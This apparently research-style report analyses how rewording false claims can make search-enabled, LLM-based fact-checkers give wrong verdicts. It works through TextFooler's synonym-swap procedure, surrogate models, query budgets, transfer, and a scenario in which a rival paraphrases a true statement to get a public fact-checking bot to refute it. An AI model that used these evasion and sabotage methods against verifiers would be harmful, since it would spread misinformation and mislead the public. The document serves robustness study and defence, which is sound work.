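# Adversarial claim wording and search-enabled fact-checkers: what the theory of adversarial text examples predicts

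## How a search-enabled fact-checker turns a claim into a verdict

Automated fact-checking uses software to judge whether a statement is true. A search-enabled fact-checker looks for evidence, usually on the open web, and then has a language model compare it with the statement. Researchers build such systems because people produce claims much faster than journalists can check them. Demand may be growing too. Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) that Meta's decision to end its partnerships with professional fact-checkers increases reliance on automatic tools.

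Rewording a false claim can lead a search-enabled fact-checker to change its verdict and get it wrong, even if the claim's meaning and the evidence stay the same. An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose to cause an error. Computer scientists have a fair amount of theory about adversarial examples for text classifiers, which are programs that read a passage and assign it a label. A search-enabled fact-checker reads the claim and also uses it to find other text, so how much of the theory still applies depends on how the fact-checker works.

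### One false claim, step by step

*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) includes the example claim "Fiji's largest island is Kauai", which is false because Kauai is in Hawaii. The system described in *ClaimCheck* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2025) would handle it roughly as follows.

ClaimCheck first searches Google for the claim to see whether an established outlet such as PolitiFact or Snopes has already checked it. It probably finds nothing for a mistake about Fijian geography. A language model then rewrites the claim, adding the date, the speaker and the place where it appeared. The model generates questions from the rewritten claim, which here might be "What is the largest island of Fiji?" and "Where is Kauai?" It turns each question into a shorter search query, because full questions make long queries that return poor results. ClaimCheck excludes any results newer than the claim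 and works with the top five pages.

The model reads those pages one at a time. If a page doesn't answer the question but bears strongly on the claim, ClaimCheck saves it. It discards pages that do neither. If it discards all five, it marks the question as unanswerable and passes that result on as evidence. After one more check for relevance, the model judges the claim against the collected answers and returns a verdict with a short explanation of how the evidence supports it. For the Kauai claim, the verdict should be "refuted".

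The final comparison matters too, because finding pages and reading them are separate skills, and a system can be bad at either. On 500 real-world claims, ClaimCheck gave the right verdict 62.6% of the time with a small open model that Putta and colleagues had trained for that last step, and 28.0% of the time with a copy without that training.

Newer designs loosen the fixed order of steps. *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (2026) tests an agent, a language model that picks its own next action. The agent can use tools for up to eight rounds and is instructed to start with a web search. *OpenFC* (2026) describes a single compact model trained to control the whole process, including how to reword queries, which sources to inspect and when to stop. The agent in *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (2026) uses written guides to human fact-checkers' skills, such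 as building queries for different types of claim and judging when the evidence is sufficient. The pipeline in *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) is simpler. It splits a claim into sub-claims but sends the original claim to Google unchanged.

If the fact-checker sends the raw claim to the search engine, an attacker who rewords the claim is also writing the search query. If a model rewrites the claim first, it may clean up odd wording, or it may misread the wording and search for the wrong thing.

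### Verdict labels and the FEVER benchmark

Much of the research on attacks uses FEVER, a benchmark (a shared test set) of 185,445 short claims that Thorne and colleagues released in 2018. Annotators wrote the claims from Wikipedia sentences and altered many of them, for example by negating a claim or swapping one name for another. In a separate step, annotators gave each claim one of three labels. "Supported" and "refuted" mean that selected Wikipedia sentences give strong reason to believe the claim true or false. "Not enough information" means that no amount of information in Wikipedia would settle it.

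For claims labeled "supported" or "refuted", the annotators also marked the sentences that settle the claim, called the gold evidence. Researchers often give these sentences, instead of search results, to the verifier, the part of a fact-checker that compares claim and evidence. FEVER's strict score credits a correct "supported" or "refuted" label only if the system also returns correct evidence. Thorne and colleagues' first system scored 31.87% under that rule and 50.91% on labels alone, so many of its correct labels rested on the wrong sentences. When they checked 961 of its errors by hand, they found that the search had returned no correct evidence in 58.27% of them. Systems have improved greatly since, but it is still useful to separate search errors from reading errors.

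It can be hard to tell "refuted" from "not enough information". Thorne and colleagues discuss the claim "Shakira is Canadian", paired with a sentence describing her as a Colombian singer. They advised annotators to choose "not enough information", since a person can hold two citizenships. Their evidence against the Kauai claim is the sentence "Kauai is the oldest Hawaiian Island", which never mentions Fiji, so the reader has to know that a Hawaiian island is not a Fijian one. A very literal verifier could reasonably decline to refute the claim.

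Other datasets and systems use different sets of labels. Putta and colleagues tested ClaimCheck on AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims from 50 fact-checking organisations. AVeriTeC has a fourth label for conflicting or cherry-picked evidence. Some systems use only "true" and "false".

### Keyword retrieval and embedding retrieval

Commercial search engines keep their ranking methods private, so experiments that measure retrieval tend to use open methods over a fixed collection such as Wikipedia. Keyword retrieval scores a page by the words it shares with the query. The standard formula, BM25, gives more weight to rare words, adds less to the score for each repetition of a word, and adjusts for page length. It ignores word order. In the Kauai claim, "Kauai" contributes most of the score because few pages contain it, so a rewording that replaces the name with a nickname removes most of the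 match.

Embedding retrieval uses a neural network to turn each text into a long list of numbers, which represents a point in a space where texts with similar meanings should lie close together. The system places the query in the same space and returns the nearest pages, so a page can match even if it shares no words with the query. Whether a nickname for Kauai is placed near the right page depends on what the network learned in training, so nobody can tell from the wording.

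In *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*, Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026) tested keyword search with BM25 and embedding search with Contriever. They measured recall at k, the share of the gold evidence that appears in the first k results.

### Why the claim appears twice

An ordinary text classifier is a function of its input: it takes a text c and returns a label f(c). For a search-enabled fact-checker, Ou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DECEIVE-AFC*, write instead

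f(c, E(c)) = (y, j)

where c is the claim, E(c) is the evidence that the system retrieves for it, y is the verdict and j is the justification. The claim appears once as the thing to judge and once inside E, as the thing that determines what the judge gets to read.

Suppose an attacker replaces c with a reworded claim c′. The system now computes f(c′, E(c′)), so the rewording can affect the verdict by two routes. In the direct route, the verifier can give a different verdict on the same evidence because the claim is worded differently. Comparing f(c, E(c)) with f(c′, E(c)) isolates this effect by keeping the old evidence. In the retrieval route, the search returns different pages, and even a perfect verifier is limited to those pages. This effect is the difference between f(c, E(c)) and f(c, E(c′)), where the original claim is judged on the pages retrieved by the rewording.

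Experiments with gold evidence hold E fixed and so measure only the direct route. *AtomEval* (Cen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) deliberately uses this design to keep retrieval errors separate from reading errors. Results from this design are not failure rates for a whole system, which could do worse because its search may miss the evidence, or better if it rewrites the claim into plain words before judging it. In agents, the two routes also interact, because the model's reading of the first page shapes its next query.

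### An attacker who controls only the wording

In an input-only attack, the attacker controls only the wording of the claim, not the evidence, the search index or the model. Other attacks plant false evidence, which requires the attacker to get text into the sources that the checker searches. *Fact2Fiction* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) and *ADMIT* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) study attacks of this kind. A survey by Liu and colleagues lists 38 attacks on claims and 13 on evidence. Ou and colleagues argue that the input-only setting is more realistic because anyone who can submit a claim can try such an attack.

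The reworded text must still make the same false claim. An attacker who changes "Kauai" to "Viti Levu" will get the verdict "supported", but correctly, because Viti Levu is Fiji's largest island. Studies differ a lot in how strictly they enforce this requirement.

They also differ in what the attacker can see. Most assume black-box access, in which the attacker submits text and reads the output but knows nothing of the model's inner workings. That still leaves a wide range:

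- Cen and colleagues give their attacker no feedback at all. A language model writes one rewording of each claim for each type of attack, and that is that.
- Bethany, Vishwamitra and colleagues (2025), in *CAMOUFLAGE*, let the attacker see a bare true-or-false answer and try again, up to ten times per claim. Ten is then the query budget. They keep it small because commercial services limit the number of requests and charge for each one.
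- Leite and colleagues compare a "blind" attacker, who picks a style of rewording at random, with an "oracle" who sees the verifier's probabilities and keeps the most damaging version of each claim.

An attacker with a small query budget can develop rewordings on a stand-in system, called a surrogate, making as many attempts as it allows, and then submit only the final versions to the target. Success on the target is called transfer. Ou and colleagues use a language model with web search as their surrogate. Bethany and colleagues needed a surrogate to run older attacks that depend on probability scores, so they trained a small classifier on political claims. Because that classifier does not search, an attacker can learn nothing from it about the retrieval route.

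Evasion means making a false claim pass as true, which most obviously benefits whoever is spreading the claim. Leite et al. regard evasion as the fundamental goal of a real attack. Sabotage means making a true claim fail as false. He et al. mention statements from a presidential debate as a target, where an opponent could gain from either error. To sabotage a true claim by wording alone, however, the saboteur must submit it to the fact-checker. This is fairly easy where users can ask a public bot on a social platform to check something. A rival can paraphrase the candidate's true statement, ask the bot about the paraphrase, and share the verdict. It is much harder where the platform checks the candidate's own post.

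### Counting successful attacks

The usual measure is the attack success rate, or ASR. Most studies count only the claims that the system judged correctly before the rewording:

ASR = (claims judged correctly before and wrongly after) ÷ (claims judged correctly before)

Suppose a checker correctly refutes 80 of 100 false claims. The tester excludes the 20 it already got wrong and rewords the other 80. The checker now refutes 48, labels 12 as supported, and answers "not enough information" for 20. The same results give an attack success rate (ASR) of 15% (12 of 80) if success means a full reversal, and 40% (32 of 80) if any wrong verdict counts.

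Published studies use both rules. Cen and colleagues count any move away from "refuted". Bethany and colleagues treat "not enough information" from ClaimBuster, one of the checkers they attacked, as a wrong answer, reasoning that their test claims should be verifiable. Wu and colleagues count only full reversals. He and colleagues do the same, and report other wrong verdicts under a separate "system fail rate". Leite and colleagues avoid the problem by allowing only two verdicts, so the verifier must choose one even when it is uncertain.

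Each rule fits a different kind of attacker. If a platform puts warnings only on refuted claims, a verdict of "not enough information" is a success for someone who just wants a false claim to circulate without a warning. It is a failure for someone who wanted a favourable verdict to show to others.

The ASR can also mislead because its denominator includes only the claims a verifier judged correctly before the attack. Cen and colleagues started with the same 400 false claims for two verifiers, but one initially judged 375 correctly and the other 331. An ASR of 20% would therefore mean 75 newly misjudged claims for the first and about 66 for the second. A weak checker can look more robust than it is because its initial mistakes are excluded.

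The attack success rate (ASR) also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. Studies that allow retries usually count a claim as a success if any attempt works. If each attempt had an independent 15% chance of working, at least one of ten would work with probability 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%. Real attempts are not independent, since some claims probably resist every rewording, so the true figure would be lower. An ASR over ten attempts is therefore a different quantity from an ASR over one.

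## TextFooler and what the theory of adversarial text predicts

Research on adversarial examples in neural networks took off with pictures. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that they could make an image classifier give a wrong answer by changing a photograph too little for a person to notice. They treated an image as a list of numbers x, one for each pixel value, and the classifier as a function f that returns a label. For a chosen wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r that produces it:

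minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l

Here ‖r‖₂ is straight-line distance, and x + r must still be a legal image. The exact answer is hard to compute, but an approximation worked on every image they tried. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still uses much the same definition.

The direction of a change matters far more than its size. On handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1, changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise about sixteen times larger made the digits hard for people to read, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Digits altered to fool one network also fooled a smaller one 20.3% of the time, and digits altered to fool the smaller network fooled the larger one 6.6% of the time. Random noise slightly larger than these alterations caused no errors in either network.

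### Why text needs its own definition

None of this carries over directly to text because, as Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, two different sequences of text are never indistinguishable. Changing a letter creates a typo, and changing a word may change the claim. An attacker also can't make arbitrarily small changes, because words are discrete. Embeddings represent words as points in a continuous space, but Yang, Liu and colleagues (2021) warn in *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Text Attacks* that a small move in that space can end at an unrelated word.

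The perturbation budget, the limit on how much an attacker may change, is therefore harder to set for text than for images. For images, it is a maximum distance. For text, researchers count changed characters or words, or measure the distance between two sentences' embeddings. These measures can be poor guides to changes in meaning. Adding the single word "not" reverses a claim, while a good paraphrase can replace nearly every word and leave the claim intact. In *To Transfer or Not to Transfer*, Pal and Tople (2020) used the share of replaced words, as others had, and left a properly justified definition to future work.

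Morris and colleagues define an adversarial text as a changed version of a correctly classified text that meets the attacker's goal (usually any wrong label) and satisfies a set of constraints. They sort the constraints into four families, illustrated with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?":

- Semantics: the new text must keep the meaning. Changing "summer's" to "winter's" breaks this.
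- Grammaticality: the edit must not introduce grammatical errors, such as "Shall I compares thee".
- Overlap: the two texts must share most of their characters or words.
- Non-suspicion: a reader must not suspect that somebody has altered the text. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning, but nobody would take it for Shakespeare.

Different attacks have different constraints. Someone spreading a false claim hardly needs to stay close to the original wording, and readers who never saw the original can't compare the two versions. But the attacker still has to preserve the claim's meaning.

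Label preservation is a weaker requirement, under which the reworded claim only has to have the same truth value as the original. Changing "Fiji's largest island is Kauai" to "Fiji's largest island is Maui" meets this requirement because both sentences are false, although they make different claims. A rewording can also keep the meaning but change the correct label. Morris and colleagues give the example of replacing "why" with "wherefore" in the input to a hypothetical classifier that separates modern from early modern English.

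### How TextFooler works

The best-known attack of this type is TextFooler, which replaces words with synonyms. Jin, Jin and colleagues introduced it in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), and *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) still uses it as a standard test of robustness. The attacker doesn't need access to the model's inner workings, but does need to see the label it predicts and its confidence in each label. The procedure has five steps.

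1. Delete each word in turn and record how far the model's confidence in the correct label falls. For a word w in text X with correct label Y, the importance score is F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without w), where F_Y is that confidence. If the deletion flips the label, the score also includes the rise in confidence in the new label.
2. Rank the words by this score, leaving out function words such as "the" and "when".
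3. For the top word, collect up to 50 near neighbours from a set of embeddings that other researchers had adjusted to pull synonyms together. Keep those with the same part of speech.
4. Put each candidate into the sentence, and discard it if the embedding of the new sentence is too far from the old one.
5. If any remaining candidate flips the label, take the one that keeps the sentence most similar, and stop. Otherwise take the candidate that most lowers confidence in the correct label, and go on to the next word.

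Jin and colleagues ran TextFooler on 1,000 texts from each of seven datasets. Their targets included BERT, a 2018 language model that researchers commonly retrain as a classifier.

| Dataset and task | Average words | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR, film review sentences | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| IMDB, film reviews | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
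| Yelp, business reviews | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| AG News, news topics | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Fake news articles | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |
| SNLI, entailment | 8 | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% | 60 |
| MultiNLI, entailment | 11 | 85.1% | 9.6% | 15.2% | 78 |

Of the tasks TextFooler was tested on, entailment is the closest to fact-checking. An entailment model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. A verifier does nearly the same with evidence and a claim. TextFooler altered the hypothesis, which corresponds to the claim, and accuracy on SNLI fell to 4%. It changed 18.5% of the words on average, or about one and a half words in a hypothesis of average length, which is eight words.

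Even 60 queries is six times the budget that Bethany and colleagues set for CAMOUFLAGE. Because TextFooler needs confidence scores, they had to run it on a surrogate.

Jin and colleagues found it easy to make the fake-news classifier call a real article fake (sabotage, in the vocabulary of fact-checking) and much harder to make it call a fake one real (evasion). That classifier looked up no evidence, though, so the difference may come from how fake articles in that dataset were written.

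To test how much the ranking in the first two steps matters, Jin and colleagues picked which words to change at random and kept everything else the same, including the share of words changed. BERT's accuracy after the attack was then 68.3% on MR, 80.8% on AG News and 59.2% on SNLI, compared with 11.5%, 12.5% and 4.0% when the words were ranked, so the ranking clearly helps the attack. But the control attack still used the most damaging synonym for each word, so its changes weren't purely random, and it still lowered BERT's accuracy on the short SNLI sentences by 30 percentage points.

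### Transfer, and the kid who became a girl

Jin and colleagues also tested other models on the texts that had fooled one model. Their transfer table shows the other models' accuracy on these texts, so lower numbers mean more transfer.

| Dataset | Texts altered to fool | Accuracy of the other two models |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | WordCNN | WordLSTM 84.9%, BERT 90.2% |
| IMDB | WordLSTM | WordCNN 74.9%, BERT 87.9% |
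| IMDB | BERT | WordCNN 84.1%, WordLSTM 85.1% |
| SNLI | InferSent | ESIM 62.7%, BERT 67.7% |
| SNLI | ESIM | InferSent 49.4%, BERT 59.3% |
| SNLI | BERT | InferSent 58.2%, ESIM 54.6% |

Jin and colleagues call this moderate transferability, which seems to overstate the effect for the film reviews. BERT scored 90.9% on unaltered IMDB reviews and 90.2% on those altered to fool WordCNN, so almost nothing transferred. The drops on SNLI are large. ESIM fell from 86.5% on the originals to 54.6% on the texts that had fooled BERT.

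Some of that SNLI transfer may not be real, because of an error that Jin and colleagues describe. If the premise is that a kid with a red hat is running, the hypothesis "a kid is running" follows from it. If the attack replaces "kid" with "girl", the hypothesis no longer follows, since the kid might be a boy. The correct answer is now "neutral", but the experiment still counts that answer as a successful attack. A second good model will also answer "neutral", which the experiment counts as a transfer. When Jin and colleagues asked people to label original and altered texts, the labels agreed for 92% of film review sentences but only 85% of SNLI sentences.

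The same swap would be harmless in a film review. Whether an edit is valid depends on the task. Fact-checking is among the strictest tasks because a small change of detail can make a false claim true.

### How far success falls when the meaning has to survive

Jin and colleagues reported that people found the altered texts similar to the originals, with average scores of 0.91 on film review sentences and 0.86 on SNLI, where 1 means "similar". Morris and colleagues thought similarity was the wrong thing to ask about, since people may call two sentences similar just because only a few words differ. They instead asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28, which is closer to "not sure" than to "agree". One edit changed a "riveting" film to a "baffling" one. In half of the cases, a grammar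 checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original. Judges asked to identify the computer-altered film review sentences were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

They then built a stricter version, which they named TFAdjusted. It searches in the same way but must pass a grammar checker and higher similarity thresholds, which they chose to match human ratings. The minimum similarity between swapped words rose to 0.9. (Jin and colleagues give their own setting as 0.7, while Morris and colleagues list it as 0.5.) The minimum between whole sentences rose to 0.98. The attack success rate against BERT collapsed:

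| Dataset | TextFooler | TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MultiNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% |

People now rated meaning preservation at about 4 on the three review datasets. Morris and colleagues did not collect these ratings for the two entailment datasets.

The word threshold reduced the attack's success rate the most. Removing it while keeping the other constraints raised the rate back to between 52.9% and 87.1%. Removing only the sentence threshold gave rates between 22.9% and 45.0%, and removing only the grammar checker hardly changed them. A better search recovered little of the lost success. A genetic algorithm, which keeps and recombines the best of many candidates, reached 12.0% on MR under the strict constraints, against 10.6% for TextFooler's search, and used about 4,400 queries per text instead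 of 27.

A sentence threshold of 0.98 also excludes many good rewordings, particularly any that rebuild the sentence, so we can't conclude that 70 or 80 points of TextFooler's success came from changed meanings. The experiment does show that BERT usually resists the attack when the attacker may only swap close synonyms in an otherwise near-identical sentence. In one attack that still succeeded, changing "film" to "films" turned a negative prediction into a positive one. Morris and colleagues left open how BERT would perform against whole-sentence paraphrases that keep the meaning.

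### Automatic checks on meaning

People are slow and expensive, so nearly every attack uses software to decide whether a rewording is valid. Three types of check are common.

Embedding similarity compares the vectors of two words or two sentences by the angle between them, and a score of 1 means that the vectors point the same way. Networks learn these vectors largely from the surrounding words, and opposites often appear in similar contexts, so their vectors can be close. Yang and colleagues report that the nearest neighbours of "expensive" in GloVe, a widely used set of word embeddings, include "cheaper" along with "pricey" and "costly". Asking a language model to fill a gap has the same weakness, because "good" and "bad" fit equally well in "the food was ___". Jin and colleagues also note that the sentence embeddings they use respond less to changes of meaning in sentences under about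 20 words, and typical test claims are that short.

To compare two sentences, BERTScore uses a language model to give each word a vector that depends on its context. It then pairs each word with its closest match in the other sentence and averages the similarities. This averaging can hide a change to one important word. Suppose a five-word claim has one name replaced, the other four words match perfectly, and the two names have a similarity of 0.7. The average is (4 + 0.7) ÷ 5 = 0.94, which is high even though the claim is now about something else.

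An entailment check uses a model to judge whether one text follows from or contradicts another. Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024) used one in *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, where they trained a model to write adversarial paraphrases. They rejected a paraphrase if the entailment model put the probability of a contradiction at 0.2 or more. They also required a sentence similarity of at least 0.8, acceptable grammar and a similar length. They had to ban paraphrases that opened or closed with words like "however", because their paraphraser had learned to soften sentences that way.

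A contradiction check would accept changing "kid" to "girl", since "a girl is running" doesn't contradict "a kid is running". Requiring that the new claim follow from the old one would catch that swap but miss others. "Kauai is an island" follows from the false claim "Fiji's largest island is Kauai", but it is true, so a checker that supports it has made no error. It is safer to require each claim to follow from the other. But the entailment model is a classifier of much the same type as the verifier under attack, and TextFooler cut such a model's accuracy from 89.4% to 4.0%. A search for wording that the verifier misclassifies may well find wording that the entailment model misclassifies too. AtomEval, which Cen and colleagues built for fact-checking, compares claims proposition by proposition instead.

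### Certified robustness

A failed attack is weak evidence that a model is robust, because a stronger attack might succeed. Work on certified robustness therefore aims to prove that no edit from a given set can change the label.

For word substitutions, the set comes from a list of allowed replacements for each word. If a ten-word claim allows eight replacements for every word, it has 9¹⁰ versions, or about 3.5 billion, which is too many to test one by one. Interval bound propagation instead draws a box around the embeddings of each word and its replacements, then calculates, layer by layer, bounds on the values the network could produce from anything inside the boxes. If the lowest possible score for the correct label is above the highest possible score for every other label, no combination of replacements can change the answer. The method can fail to certify a safe text, because the boxes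 also contain points that correspond to no word.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness of NLP Models by Information Bottleneck*, summarise two drawbacks of training for certification. It lowers accuracy on ordinary text, and the guarantee covers only one type of attack. The second drawback is more serious for fact-checking, because the proof needs a complete list of allowed edits and nobody can list all the ways to restate a claim. The list also has to be correct. If it allows "girl" as a replacement for "kid", the certificate guarantees that the model will give the same answer to two hypotheses that deserve different ones.

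### Newer attacks on language models

Most of the numbers so far describe BERT, which is much smaller than the models in current fact-checkers. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) uses language models to write natural-sounding rewordings and tests them on two larger models from 2024, GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, in four classification tasks. It reports that the rewordings deceived the target model and also transferred well to models not used to produce them. Newer models have since overtaken both targets, so these results are evidence that scale alone did not remove the problem, but they don't show how serious it is today.

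*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) argues that attacks on classifiers, search rankers and chat models share a structure, and notes that researchers have already used synonym swaps to attack ranking models. Researchers have been slower to agree on how to evaluate attacks. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) repeats the 2020 lesson that a test must check meaning, fluency and validity as well as changed labels. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025), which runs TextFooler on newer transformers, divides the number of successful attacks by the size of the whole test set. This gives a lower attack success rate than the usual rule whenever the model misclassified some examples before the attack.

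### Why adversarial examples exist and transfer

Two explanations dominate, and researchers developed both on images.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attribute adversarial examples to linearity. A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker changes each of n inputs by a tiny amount ε, always in the direction that raises the total, the total rises by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. This shift grows with n even though ε stays the same. An image has thousands of inputs, so changes too small to see can add up to enough to change its label. Random noise has little effect because its changes mostly cancel. Neural networks are not linear overall, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that designers make them nearly linear because linear behaviour is easy to train.

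On this account, attacks transfer because models trained for the same task learn similar weights. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by altering images to fool a deep network and giving them to two simpler models, one linear and one strongly non-linear. When the linear model also misclassified an image, it chose the same wrong label as the deep network 84.6% of the time. The figure for the non-linear model was 54.3%.

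Later tests of the linear account have had mixed results. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its adversarial version do not lie in a region where the network is linear, and that the network is less linear in the adversarial direction than in random ones. Li, Fan and colleagues (2020) ran controlled experiments in *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* and listed linearity among the major causes. The strict version is probably false, but many small pushes in a consistent direction probably still explain part of the effect.

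*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes adversarial examples to the data. Training rewards a model for using any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns that people don't notice. Let y be the correct label, written as +1 or −1, and f(x) the strength of some pattern in the input. The pattern is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if that average stays positive even when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every input. Useful patterns that are not robust are fragile, and an attacker can easily flip them. On this account, adversarial examples transfer between models because separate models trained on similar data find the same fragile patterns.

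In their main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image slightly so that a standard model took it for another class, then relabelled it as that class. To a person, the whole dataset now looked mislabelled. When they picked the new classes at random, a new model trained on this data still got 63.3% of ordinary test images right on CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes, so the alterations must have carried real information about the classes. They also found that transferred attacks most often fooled the network designs that learned most from such data. They allow that other causes may exist too. One candidate is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions, so that the concepts interfere with one another. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports that, in artificial settings, transfer between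 two models rose from 5% to 98% as their internal arrangements became more alike.

The linear account fits text less well because it depends on many tiny changes, and a short claim allows only a few large ones. A word's embedding has hundreds of dimensions, but the attacker can't adjust them freely and can only choose among the embeddings of actual words.

Fragile patterns are easier to find in text. Pal and Tople made a BERT-based detector call 78% of real news articles fake just by shortening them, because the detector had picked up on length. The most direct evidence comes from *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier* (Yuan, Zheng and colleagues, 2020). They trained 63 classifiers, attacked them with synonym swaps, and searched for replacements that worked on nearly all of them. The paired synonyms often had very different associations with the labels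 in the training data. The researchers then swapped words based only on how often each one appeared with each label, without consulting any model. This fooled the classifiers on 79.0% of film review sentences and 39.6% of news items. Evidently, attackers can often fool a classifier when they know only what its training data looked like. However, the swaps could change up to 30% of the words, and nobody checked by hand how many kept the meaning.

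Yuan and colleagues also measured transfer directly. On news items, between 40% and 45% of the texts that fooled one model also fooled another of the same family. The figure was 19.0% from LSTMs, an older design, to the BERT family, and 35.7% from the BERT family to LSTMs. How a model splits text into units (characters, pieces of words or whole words) affected transfer more than its architecture or size did. The 2019 survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* had already concluded that text attacks are much less effective on a new model.

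As a defence, Zhang and colleagues added a layer to BERT that removes information not needed for the task, on the theory that fragile patterns would be removed first. Accuracy under TextFooler rose from 0.8% to 52.2% on IMDB and from 9.1% to 68.6% on AG News, with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary text. These results fit the theory but don't prove it, since compression might help for other reasons.

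### Four predictions for fact-checkers

None of these papers makes predictions about search-enabled fact-checkers. The four predictions below are this report's own, derived from those papers, and each is given with a result that would count against it.

1. Small edits suffice. For a large share of the claims that a checker first judges correctly, changing no more than about a fifth of the words can produce a wrong verdict. In a five-word claim, that is one word. The prediction fails if such edits flip only a few per cent of verdicts even after many attempts, or if only rewriting the whole sentence works.
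2. Meaning survives. Most of the rewordings that succeed still make the same claim, according to people who are asked about meaning and not about similarity. The prediction fails if most successes turn out to be different claims. Morris and colleagues' results already make it doubtful for synonym swaps. It also has to hold together with the first prediction, because small edits that work only by changing the claim are not adversarial examples at all.
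3. Rewordings transfer. Wording developed on one checker causes more wrong verdicts on another than the same number of ordinary paraphrases would. The prediction fails if the two do equally well. A fair test has to discard rewordings that changed the claim, since any competent checker will change its verdict on those.
4. Guided search beats random change. With the same limits on editing and the same number of attempts, an attacker who uses the checker's answers to choose the next rewording causes more errors than one who chooses blindly. The prediction fails if blind choice does as well. This one has the strongest support from text classifiers, but the comparison is easy to get wrong: the best of ten guided attempts should face the best of ten random ones, not a single random try.

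## What retrieval does to a small change in the claim

The four predictions rest on experiments with classifiers that read only the text under attack. In a search-enabled fact-checker, a small edit to the claim can have a large effect by changing which pages the search returns, even if the verifier is hardly sensitive to wording. An edit can also be harmless because the search returns the same refuting page however the claim is phrased.

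### Dividing the change between the two routes

Nobody can subtract one label from another, so let f now stand for a score: the probability that the verifier gives to "refuted". If an attacker replaces the claim c with c′, the score changes by f(c′, E(c′)) − f(c, E(c)). Adding and subtracting f(c′, E(c)), the score for the new wording on the old evidence, splits this change in two:

[f(c′, E(c)) − f(c, E(c))] + [f(c′, E(c′)) − f(c′, E(c))]

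The first bracket is the direct route. To measure it, an experimenter must save the pages retrieved for the original claim and give them to the verifier with the new wording. The second bracket is the retrieval route. To measure it, the experimenter must give the verifier the reworded claim, c′, both times and change only the text sent to the search engine.

The sizes of the two parts depend on which swap comes first. Suppose that the four possible combinations give these probabilities of "refuted":

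| | Pages found with c | Pages found with c′ |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier reads c | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Verifier reads c′ | 0.80 | 0.30 |

The total fall is 0.60. If the wording changes first, the direct route accounts for 0.10 and the retrieval route for 0.50. If the evidence changes first, each accounts for 0.30. Both splits are correct, and they differ because the new wording does more damage when the evidence is weak. A study that runs all four combinations of wording and evidence can report both splits or their average, which here is 0.20 for the direct route and 0.40 for the retrieval route. A study that runs only three has to state which order it used.

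Published robustness tests may divide the problem differently. *RARE* (Zeng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) studies retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers questions using retrieved text. One score fixes the correct document and varies the question, which isolates the direct route under ideal evidence. Another fixes the question and varies the document. Systems did consistently worse on the second, but the researchers had altered the documents, in some cases by deleting the answer, so the result doesn't show that retrieval is the larger problem for reworded questions. An overall score averages over every pairing of a question version with a document version, so it mixes the two routes.

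### A bound on the whole system

A function is Lipschitz if there is a constant K such that its output never moves by more than K times the movement of its input. A small K would mean that small rewordings have small effects. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, proves a bound of this kind for a language model with a retriever:

K_s ≤ K_fD · K_r + K_fX

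- K_s is the constant for the whole system.
- K_r limits how far the set of retrieved documents moves for each unit of change in the claim.
- K_fD limits how far the verdict score moves for each unit of change in the documents, with the claim fixed.
- K_fX limits how far the verdict score moves for each unit of change in the claim, with the documents fixed.

K_fD and K_r multiply because a change in the claim changes the retrieved documents, which in turn change the score. K_fX covers the claim's direct effect on the score. The proof uses an intermediate point, the old claim with the new documents. Changing the documents moves the score by at most K_fD · K_r times the change in the claim, and then changing the claim moves it by at most K_fX times that change. The total change in the score can't exceed the sum of these two bounds. Maloyan changes the documents first, the opposite order from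 the split above. The order doesn't affect the bound because each constant covers the worst case over all claims and all sets of documents.

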